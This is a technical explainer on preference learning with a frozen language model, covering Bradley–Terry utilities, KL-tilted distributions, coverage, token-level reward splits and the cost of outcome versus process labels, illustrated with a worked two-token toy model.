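# Learning a hidden utility over whole model outputs when the model is kept fixed

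## A fixed model, complete outputs and a hidden utility

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, written x, it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time until it produces a special stop token. The complete output, written y, is everything from the first token to the stop token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability that the model answers prompt x with exactly y, written π_ref(y|x), is therefore the product of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in y. The model's weights, the numbers that determine all these probabilities, stay fixed. Researchers call such a model frozen, or the reference policy, because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that chooses actions.

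Usually nobody can write down a formula for what makes one of the model's answers better than another, but people can look at two answers and say which one they prefer. Learning a latent utility starts from the assumption that every complete output has an unobserved number u(x,y) that drives these choices, and tries to recover that number from the choices alone.

In practice, we draw two or more complete outputs from the frozen model for the same prompt and record which one a judge picks. After repeating this for many prompts, we fit a reward model û(x,y) whose scores account for the picks as well as possible. For a new prompt, we draw several outputs from the same frozen model and score them with û. The simplest option is to return the top-scoring output, which is known as best-of-N when there are N draws. Another is to choose an output at random, with odds that favour high scores. Most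 papers use "reward" for both u and û, adding "true" or "latent" for u and "learned" or "proxy" for û. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the learned reward model as a stand-in for the user's utility function.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking people for absolute scores instead of comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of this procedure to language models. People found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Another AI model can do the comparing instead of a person, and for mathematics or code a program can often check the answer. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study the simplest kind of utility, given by such a check, which is 1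 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other.

A toy model illustrates these quantities. It has a single prompt, so x drops out of the notation, and each output is exactly two tokens long, with each token either A or B. The first token is A with probability 0.8. After an A, the second token is A or B with equal probability; after a B, it is A with probability 0.9. The outputs AA and AB therefore have probability 0.40 each, BA has 0.18 and BB has 0.02. The judge's hidden utilities are 1 for AA, 2 for BB and 0 for the other two. The frozen model produces the best output, BB, once in fifty draws on average, and the average utility of its outputs is 0.40 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.44.

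### When the weights stay fixed

The simplest reason to keep a model fixed is that its weights are unavailable. Companies offer many of their strongest models only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Monte Carlo* that this rules out most reinforcement learning, which needs the weights to compute how to change them. Some companies have sold fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) through the same interface, but they can withdraw it. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

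Another reason to keep the model fixed is that fine-tuning a large model is expensive and complex. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for steering the frozen model with a small second model instead. Keeping the model fixed also adds flexibility, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) stresses, because only the scoring and selection have to change when the objective changes.

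A frozen model also appears inside ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard recipe for training on preferences, engineers begin with a model that already follows instructions reasonably well. They sample pairs of answers from it, collect preferences and fit a reward model, and only then begin to change the original model's weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence. Until the weights change, every comparison is between outputs of one fixed model, so the problem of learning û is the one described above. Ziegler and colleagues ran some experiments entirely on such comparisons, and in others kept collecting new ones as the model changed.

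Where developers have the weights, much current training updates them. Hwang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the dominant way to turn language models into agents, with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Hanneke and colleagues describe the variant of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing an automatic check. But a frozen model can compete with a trained one. On three agent tasks (shopping on a website, simulated science experiments and a Minecraft-style crafting game), Hwang and colleagues left the model unchanged, trained a separate scorer to steer it, and beat methods that only vary the prompt. As they spent more computation on each task, they overtook GRPO as well. That extra computation is needed at every use, whereas training happens once.

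### From utilities to choices

To recover utilities from choices one needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces to a paper of 1952 by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry on the method of paired comparisons. Under this rule a judge who sees outputs y and y' prefers y with probability

P(y preferred to y') = exp(u(x,y)) / [exp(u(x,y)) + exp(u(x,y'))] = σ(u(x,y) − u(x,y')),

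where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(u(x,y)) gives the second form.

In the toy model, AA beats AB with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, BB beats AB with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and AB and BA are equally likely to beat each other. The rule fixes the unit of utility, since each extra unit multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same number to the utility of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and a utility can be known only up to certain shifts of this kind. In the natural extension to more than two outputs, the judge picks each output with probability proportional to exp(u). Ziegler and colleagues used this extension because their labelers chose the best of four continuations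 at a time.

The rule includes randomness because people often disagree about which output is best. When the members of Ziegler's team made such four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Team members agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. These figures are equally consistent with noise around one shared utility and with people wanting different things. The Bradley–Terry model uses a single u for everybody, so it treats both kinds of disagreement as noise.

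### Utility against distance from the frozen model

If û were perfect, the policy with the highest expected utility would put all its probability on the single best output (or on several, if they tie), which in the toy model means always answering BB. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It happens even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, and they consider it a defect of the objective itself. They accept that there is a case for wanting only the single best answer in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution over answers lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

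A more practical reason to hold back, even for someone who wants only one answer, is that û is imperfect. Ziegler and colleagues kept their trained model near the original partly so that it would stay in the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, this restraint was also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged only style and the task relied on the restraint to keep the text coherent and on topic.

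The standard compromise is to look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[u(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average utility of outputs drawn from π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the frozen model, and the positive number β sets its weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far π has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

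This quantity is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of the output's probability under π divided by its probability under the frozen model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π can produce an output that the frozen model cannot. For "always BB", the policy that always chooses the best answer, it is log(1/0.02) = log 50 ≈ 3.9, so with β = 1 this policy scores 2 − 3.9 = −1.9. That is much worse than leaving the frozen model unchanged, which has no penalty and scores 0.44.

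Which policy scores highest? Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full, and it is short. Put both terms of J under one average:

J(π) = −β · E_{y∼π}[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − u(x,y)/β].

Now multiply each frozen probability by exp(u(x,y)/β), and divide by the sum of the results so that they add up to one:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β).

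Taking logarithms of this definition gives u(x,y)/β = log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + log Z(x). Substitute that into J, and the frozen probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique best policy. It is the tilted distribution, which reweights each output of the frozen model by the exponential of its utility.

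For the toy model with β = 1 the calculation takes four lines.

| Output | Frozen probability | Utility | Frozen probability × exp(utility) | Tilted probability | Tilted ÷ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| AB | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| BA | 0.18 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| BB | 0.02 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.08 | 4.07 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 1.815, and J reaches log Z ≈ 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the frozen model. BB has the highest utility, and tilting quadruples its probability, but AA is still more than seven times as likely because it was common under the frozen model. The balance depends on β. At β = 0.25, the probability of BB rises to about 0.73 and that of AA falls to 0.27. At β = 4, the probability of BB is only 0.03 and the distribution is close to the frozen one.

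Average utility rises from 0.44 to 0.76, a gain of 0.32. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that this gain always equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the tilted distribution to the frozen model and one in the opposite direction. Here they are 0.166 and 0.156, which add up to 0.32. The paper also rewrites the gain as a covariance under the frozen model, which lets one estimate it from the frozen model's samples and their scores before building anything. They also note that maximizing average utility with a KL divergence of at most ε again gives a tilted distribution, with β set by ε.

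Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the frozen model as the prior, exp(u/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* traces the mathematics to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. The Bayesian interpretation separates choosing a target distribution from producing samples from it. Fine-tuning approximates the target by changing the model's weights, while other methods keep the weights fixed and approximate the same target by sampling. A bad result can therefore come from a badly chosen target or from a bad approximation to a good one.

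With a frozen model, only the sampling route is open, and the obstacle is Z, which sums over all possible outputs. The toy sum has four terms, but Ziegler and colleagues had the model write 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes more than 10^112 possible outputs. Nobody has to compute that sum, because outputs drawn from the frozen model already appear in the proportions π_ref. It is enough to draw N of them and pick one with probability proportional to exp(û/β), and the approximation improves as N grows. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the same task, approximating the tilted distribution using only samples from the fixed model and evaluations of the reward. Methods of this kind score complete outputs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts them with methods that alter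 the next-token probabilities during generation, which need a score for unfinished text.

### Coverage

All of this works only if the frozen model produces good answers often enough for someone to find them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with two numbers. Take any policy π that one would like to match, and compare its probabilities with those of the frozen model. The average coverage coefficient is

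C = E_{y∼π}[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

and the worst-case, or uniform, coefficient is the largest value that the same ratio takes on any output:

C∞ = sup_y π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

Both coefficients equal 1 when π is the frozen model, and C never exceeds C∞. Large values mean poor coverage. For the toy model's tilted distribution, the last column of the table gives C∞ ≈ 4.1, and weighting that column by the tilted probabilities gives C ≈ 1.4. For "always BB", the only relevant ratio is 1/0.02, so both coefficients are 50.

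C∞ is the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs to produce one exact sample from π. The method draws an output from the frozen model, keeps it with probability equal to its ratio divided by C∞, and draws again if the output is rejected. This takes about four draws on average for the tilted distribution and fifty for "always BB". For their acceptable-or-not utilities, Hanneke and colleagues use a related condition, that the frozen model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ. Then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) draws are enough to include an acceptable answer with probability 1 − ε. If only BB were acceptable, 150 draws would be enough for a 95% chance of including it.

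The average coefficient C limits how much larger the error in û can be on outputs from π than on outputs from the frozen model. Suppose û has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the frozen model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on outputs from π is at most 0.1 × √C. This bound is 0.12 for the tilted distribution and 0.71 for "always BB". The error can reach 0.71 because BB makes up just 2% of the frozen model's samples, so û can be wrong by that much about BB, right about everything else, and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can avoid this dependence on C in the worst case.

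The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose π gives probability 0.001 to an output that the frozen model produces once in a million draws. The ratio is 1,000, so C∞ is at least 1,000, but the output adds only 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to C. Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be much larger than C in general, which makes any guarantee that relies on C∞ correspondingly weak. If the frozen model cannot produce an output at all, both coefficients are infinite for every policy that does produce it. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but in practice an answer with probability 10^−12 will never be sampled and shown to a judge.

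## How a reward for the whole output differs from a reward for each token

The utility u(x,y) is a single number for a complete output, but the frozen model generates that output one token at a time. Reinforcement learning has two ways to formalize this, and research on language models uses both.

### One action or many

One approach treats the whole output as a single action. Given a prompt x, the model produces an output y and receives the reward u(x,y), and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and each possible output is an action, or "arm".

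When each token has its own reward, generating an output can be modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions earn rewards and lead from one state to the next. Each action is a choice of token, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Choosing a token adds it to that text, and the episode ends at the stop token. The reward r(s,a) is a number for token a in state s, and the total reward of an output is the sum over its tokens.

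If judges assess only complete outputs, one can set every token's reward to zero except the last, which equals u(x,y). Rewarding each token is then equivalent to rewarding the whole output. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that this is because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result, so the output depends only on the prompt and the tokens chosen. The paper concludes that modelling partial outputs is unnecessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) agrees that each step has only one possible result, but sees a use for token rewards because step rewards learned from preferences are often spread over an episode in a helpful way. This cannot happen when the whole output is treated as a single action.

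Most reinforcement learning discounts rewards, multiplying them by some γ below 1 for every step of delay. Work on preferences almost always sets γ to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is because the score is for the completion as a whole. With γ = 0.99, the utility of a 500-token answer would be discounted to less than 1% of its value at the first token.

Unlike the utility, the penalty for diverging from the frozen model can be split by token. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is a sum with one term per token. Training programs often apply this penalty at each token and add the learned reward at the end. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) remark in *From r to Q* that this mixture is odd, because engineers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise it in an MDP.

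What counts as a whole output is also a choice. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) treat a chatbot's whole answer as one action in a longer conversation, and object that standard practice ignores later turns without explaining why. A utility for single answers also ignores them unless judges consider how each answer affects the rest of the conversation.

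### What a sum of token rewards can express

In the toy model the utilities are 1 for AA, 2 for BB and 0 for AB and BA. This judge wants the two tokens to match, much as a reader might want an answer that starts in British spelling to stay in it. Suppose we try to write the utility as a reward r₁ for the first token plus a reward r₂ for the second, where each depends only on the token and its position. Then

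u(AA) + u(BB) = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = u(AB) + u(BA),

because both sides contain the same four rewards. But the left side is 3 and the right side is 0. Adding a constant to all four utilities doesn't help, since it raises both sides equally. Rewards of this kind cannot even rank the outputs correctly: if AA scored above AB and BB above BA, the left side would have to exceed the right.

The problem disappears if a token's reward can depend on the whole prefix. For a two-token output, we can give the first token a reward of zero and the second a reward of u, because the prefix and the last token together determine the output. The same method works for any utility and any length, with the last token receiving the full utility. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as one that rewards each successive step of an output, and treats a model that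 gives one reward to the whole output as the trivial case with a single step.

So token rewards that depend on the prefix can express everything that a utility can. The trouble is that they contain more numbers than the utility determines. Choose any number Φ(s) for every unfinished prefix s, including the bare prompt, and let Φ be zero for complete outputs. Then change every token reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

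where s′ is s with the token a added. When we add up the rewards of an output, each Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except for the one at the start. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same cancellation for the general case with discounting. Every output for the prompt therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(x), which leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged.

This change is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it never alters which policy is best. They also proved that no other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, guarantees this without more knowledge of the MDP.

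For text, shaping accounts for all the freedom in the token rewards. Suppose the token rewards r give every output for a prompt a total that is higher by the same constant c than the token rewards r′ do. For each prefix s, we can define Φ(s) as c plus the sum of r′ − r over the tokens in s. This is well defined because only one path leads to each prefix. Φ is zero on complete outputs, and adding its change at each token to r gives r′. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in MDPs generally, even unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories leave step rewards open to shaping and don't constrain the rewards for steps that can never occur. In both the toy model and real outputs, the judge's choices leave one number undetermined for each unfinished prefix. The toy model has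 three such prefixes (the start, A and B).

### The split given by log-probability ratios

One way of dividing the utility among tokens comes from the tilted distribution π_β, which most papers write as π*. To find the probability that an output drawn from π_β begins with prefix s, add up its probabilities over all completions of s:

π_β(s|x) = π_ref(s|x) · E[exp(u(x,y)/β) | s] / Z(x).

The expectation is over the complete outputs that the frozen model would produce from s. Now define the soft prefix value

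V(s) = β · log E[exp(u(x,y)/β) | s].

At the start this is β · log Z(x), and for a complete output it is simply u(x,y). The probability of token a after s is the probability of the longer prefix s′ divided by that of s. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

β · log[π_β(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = V(s′) − V(s).

The left side is the token's log-ratio reward, which is the log of the ratio between its probability under the tilted distribution and its probability under the frozen model. The right side is the change in soft value when we add that token. Over a complete output, these changes sum to u(x,y) − V(start), so this is a valid way to split the reward across tokens. Potential-based shaping with Φ = V gives the same split when applied to the reward that puts everything on the last token. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same formula from the Bellman equations, which relate each state's value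 to the values of the states after it.

In the toy model with β = 1,

- V(A) = log(0.5 · e + 0.5) ≈ 0.62,
- V(B) = log(0.1 · e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49,
- V(start) = log 1.815 ≈ 0.60.

For BB, the first token gets V(B) − V(start) ≈ −0.10 and the second gets 2 − V(B) ≈ 1.51. Up to rounding, they add up to u(BB) − V(start) ≈ 1.40. The first token of the best possible answer gets a negative reward because the frozen model usually follows B with A, and BA has zero utility, not because the judge penalizes B itself.

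Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that V always lies between the average and the maximum utility of the completions. V approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero. The table shows how β affects the token rewards.

| Split | First A | First B | A after A | B after A | A after B | B after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
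| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average value (very large β) | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 1.80 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.49 | 1.51 |
| Soft value, β = 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −1.43 | 0.57 |
| Maximum value (β near 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

All five rows predict the same choices between complete outputs, but B is a bad way to start in the second row and a good one in the fourth. The frozen model matters as much as β does. If the model followed B with another B half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the reward for the first B at β = 1 would rise from −0.10 to 0.59, with the same judge and utilities.

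The entries in the last row are optimal advantages, which measure how much each action lowers the best total still within reach. Starting with A lowers it by 1, because BB, worth 2, is no longer possible and AA is worth only 1. Knox and colleagues argue that people who compare fragments of behaviour respond more to this loss, which they call regret, than to the reward collected inside the fragment. The two accounts predict the same choices between complete outputs to the same prompt, so ordinary preference data cannot distinguish them.

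Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of arbitrary fragments would remove the freedom to reshape the rewards, provided the judge adds up the reward within each fragment. If people instead judge fragments by their advantages, as Knox and colleagues propose, the same fitting procedure would recover advantages and the researcher would mistake them for rewards.

### Token rewards inside a preference-trained model

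Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a copy of the frozen model on comparisons. The learned reward for a complete output is β times the log of the ratio of the copy's probability for that output to the original's. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so anyone with both models can compute a number for every token. Rafailov and colleagues interpret these numbers as token rewards that the copy has learned implicitly. They prove that any set of token rewards has an equivalent set in log-ratio form, with the same best policy and the same predicted preferences between complete outputs.

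"From r to Q*" also examines token rewards in practice. Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. It was then tested on two summaries of a post about a job negotiation, one correct and one altered to give a higher salary and a more senior position. The token rewards changed at the wrong salary and position and stayed about the same elsewhere, although all the judgements used in training were about complete summaries. The paper presents this as qualitative evidence from a few examples and calls for larger studies.

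The theorem adds less to the examples than it may seem, because the identity behind it is so general. Yuan and colleagues show that the running sum of log-ratios up to any token is the soft prefix value of the total log-ratio, whatever the training objective. The proof doesn't require any training. If the copy were replaced with a model whose weights are random, its log-ratios would still split a total utility consistently across tokens, but it would be a utility that nobody holds. Consistency between token scores and the total therefore can't be evidence that the total is right.

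Even if the total were exactly right, a valid split would not be evidence of which token the judge disliked. In the toy model, the judge gives AB no reward because its tokens don't match, and changing either one would fix it. At β = 1 the split puts −0.62 on the second token and 0.02 on the first, because the mismatch appears only when the second token arrives. When the fit is good, the log-ratio measures how much each token changes the answer's prospects if the frozen model writes the rest. This probably explains the salary example. A wrong figure lowers those prospects where it appears, because the frozen model is unlikely to correct it later.

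*MT-RewardTree* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested token rewards in translation. The researchers took a partial translation, added each of the two most likely next tokens, had a model finish the translation three times from each, and scored the results with COMETKiwi, an automatic quality metric. The token with the higher average score counted as the right choice. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on pairs of ordinary complete translations gave the right token the higher reward 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on pairs of translations that shared a prefix and then split at the token in question raised this to 66.0%. The right choices are estimates of average prefix value, which is what log-ratios should contain in theory, so the test is fair in that respect. It doesn't test whether log-ratios match a person's objection to a particular word.

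Other evidence is mixed as well. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the token rewards of a DPO model on a pair of answers. The rewards were nearly uniform, except that they were lower on several plainly wrong tokens, and they did not reflect subtler differences. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio reward models with ones that compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. The log-ratio models relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalised worse as a result. This is a disadvantage if the aim is only to score complete outputs, where splitting the reward by token has no use.

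The preference data may also have little to do with why scores concentrate on the relevant words. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with a line about the user in the prompt (for instance that they prefer mornings) and once with that line empty. The log-probabilities differed mostly on the tokens that the added information concerned, although nobody had trained the model on that user's choices. A language model has already learned a lot about which words matter to a request, and fine-tuning on comparisons may mostly bring this out.

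### Spreading one score over the tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output are responsible for its score. It matters most in training, where a single score for a long answer gives a noisy signal about each token. GRPO, for example, applies the same coefficient to every token in an answer, so a good answer's weakest sentence is reinforced as much as its best. Since comparisons between whole outputs don't determine how to divide a score among tokens, any method that divides it has to use other information or assumptions.

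In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume a rule for combining token rewards into one score, then fit token rewards between 0 and 1 so that the scores reproduce the preferences. With a plain sum, twenty mediocre tokens at 0.5 beat ten excellent ones at 0.9, so the paper also offers an average and soft versions of the maximum and minimum. The soft maximum suits tasks where one key token largely determines how good the output is. In a 2025 update, they report follow-up results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO. The model that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 49.3 on the Arena-Hard benchmark with token-level rewards and 36.6 with one reward per answer.

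That large gain is in training, where shaping can make the best policy much easier to find without changing which policy is best. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm learned faster from advantages, even estimated ones, than from the true reward that had generated the preferences. A split of the reward across tokens can help learning even if it doesn't correspond to anything in the judge's mind.

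The reward model can also provide detail about individual tokens. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep a reward model frozen and calculate how its score for an answer would change if each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, changed slightly. From this they estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the score. They give more weight to tokens where GRPO's update looks most useful. The weights average 1 within each answer and never reverse the direction of the update. The method beat plain GRPO on average in all four settings they tried, with models from the Qwen and Llama families. But the gradients describe û only near one particular text, so any error in û about that text also affects the token weights.

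A language model can also be used to score individual tokens. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *T-REG* that DPO's token rewards lack direct guidance. They prompt a model to improve an answer and then to worsen it, and compare the probability of each original token under the two prompts. Using the result as a mild constraint during DPO improved win rates by up to 3.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.4 on another. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses no outside signal. It periodically measures each token's importance by the size of its log-ratio reward, and lets the probabilities of more important tokens move further from those of the frozen model. This seems likely to reinforce any errors already in the rewards.

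In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) doubt that tokens are the right unit for rewards. They call deriving token rewards directly from one score ill-posed, because people judge claims, refusals and tone, which take about a sentence to express. Their method replaces each sentence with variants and measures how the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to divide the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Dividing the score by token alone was more prone to instability early in training, especially at high learning rates. Their evidence that using sentences improves the final answers is weaker. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the full method beat its sentence-only variant more clearly than its token-only variant, but the order was reversed when a reward model was the judge. Yang and colleagues also moved from single tokens to longer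 segments of text in their follow-up work.

One good argument for rewarding tokens is that judges do sometimes react to a single word. Chen and colleagues accept this, and keep a token-level step because a wrong name, number or negation can overturn the meaning of a sentence. If an answer contains "Rome is the capital of Spain", most readers could point to the mistake. But which word is wrong depends on the question. The mistake is "Rome" if the model was asked for the capital of Spain, and "Spain" if it was asked what Rome is the capital of. The log-ratio split would tend to get both cases right, because the chance of a good answer falls sharply at a different word in each. But it would locate the mistake using what the frozen model was likely to write next, since a judge who only picked the better of two answers never said which word was wrong.

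## What it costs to have one label per output instead of one per step

A judge can show where an output went wrong by giving a verdict on every step (process labels) instead of one on the whole output (an outcome label). In experiments a step is usually a line of a mathematical solution, though it could be a token. Process labels cost more because somebody has to examine every line, while a program can often check a final answer for almost nothing. They are worth paying for only if we learn more from them than from the outcome labels the same money would buy.

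Most of the theory assumes that utility is the sum of rewards over H steps. The reward for step h, r(s_h, a_h), depends only on the state s_h, which describes the output so far, and the action a_h, which is the next piece of text. Process labels give the learner each step's reward, while outcome labels give only the total.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose each output has two steps, each A or B, and its utility is the sum of its steps' rewards, which depend only on position and letter. If AA has utility 0.9, AB 0.5 and BA 0.6, we can infer that choosing B instead of A lowers the utility by 0.3 at the first step and 0.4 at the second, even though nobody labelled individual steps. If BB was too rare to appear in the data, we can still predict its utility from the others as 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2.

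With noisy totals and many steps, least squares does the same job. Given n labelled outputs with totals U₁, …, U_n and a class R of candidate reward functions, we choose the function r̂ in R that minimises

Σ_i [ Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) − U_i ]²,

where the inner sum runs over the steps of output i. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, bound the error of this estimate. They assume that the true rewards are in R and that every total lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average utility that r̂ predicts for a policy π differs from the true average by at most a constant times

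H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here |R| is the number of candidate functions, and C_sa is the step-level coverage coefficient. C_sa is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the probability that π passes through the pair to the probability that the frozen model does. The more familiar coefficient C∞ is the largest such ratio over complete outputs, and it can be much larger. If the frozen model chooses A or B by a coin flip at each of 20 positions and π always writes the same 20 letters, C∞ is 2^20, a little over a million, while C_sa is 2 if the state records only the position.

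The guarantee covers average totals, not individual step rewards, which shaping can alter without changing any total. When r̂ is used to choose a policy, C_sa has to be small for every policy under consideration, because the policy that looks best under r̂ may be one that the data cover badly. Jia and colleagues avoid this requirement with a pessimistic method, which evaluates each policy under the least favourable model that still fits the data and needs good coverage only of the best policy.

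### Why step-level coverage is enough

It is surprising that C_sa suffices, because errors in step rewards can cancel. An estimate might be 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at another, yet fit the totals perfectly. A new policy that combined the steps differently could seemingly collect all the positive errors and none of the negative ones.

The two-step example shows why it can't. Suppose r̂ is 0.1 too high for A at the first step and 0.1 too low for B. To keep the totals right, the error at the second step would have to be −0.1 after an A and +0.1 after a B. But the state at the second step includes only the position, so the second error can't depend on the first letter. Errors always cancel only if they are the same for both letters at each step, such as +0.1 at the first step and −0.1 at the second, and these cancel for every policy.

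Jia and colleagues extend this to small errors. Given a state in the middle of an output, the parts before and after it are independent under the frozen model, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the two parts' errors. If the total error varies little, both parts' errors must be nearly constant. States where this fails must be rare under the frozen model, and π visits them at most C_sa times as often as the frozen model does. A new policy can recombine pieces of outputs only at states they share, and at nearly all of these states the pieces have almost the same error whatever route led there. Applying this argument over H steps adds a factor to the error bound that is polynomial in H rather than exponential.

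### The price in labelled outputs

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find that about H⁴ · C_sa/ε² labelled outputs are enough to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also construct problems where C_sa is at most 2 and any method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² labelled outputs.

Ren and Xie's bound is smaller than the earlier one, H³ · C_sa · log|R|/ε², by a factor of H, although it looks larger at first because the two papers use different scales. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so totals run from 0 to H, and an error of ε on their scale is an error of ε/H on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting the earlier bound to their scale turns its H³ into H⁵, and converting their bound to the 0-to-1 scale turns its H⁴ into H².

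Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² for learning with process labels, and conclude that outcome labels require one extra factor of H. Their hard case suggests that the increase can be larger. It is a chain of H steps with two actions each, one better than the other by a small margin Δ, and the frozen model picks between them at random. The judge returns a single verdict worth either 0 or H, whose average equals the true total. A learner that can't tell the better action from the worse loses about HΔ, so it has to detect a margin of about ε/H at each step. The number of outputs needed is roughly the variance of the label divided by the square of that margin. The table gives this rough estimate for three kinds of label on the same chain, ignoring constants.

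| Label | Variance that hides one step's effect | Outputs needed | With H = 20 and ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy pass or fail for each step | about 1/4 | H²/ε² | 100 |
| The number of passes | about H/4 | H³/ε² | 2,000 |
| One verdict worth 0 or H | about H²/4 | H⁴/ε² | 40,000 |

One factor of H appears because noise from the other steps hides each step's effect, and the other because a single pass/fail label reports the total only coarsely. A judge who could report the total on a finer scale would remove the second factor without labeling individual steps.

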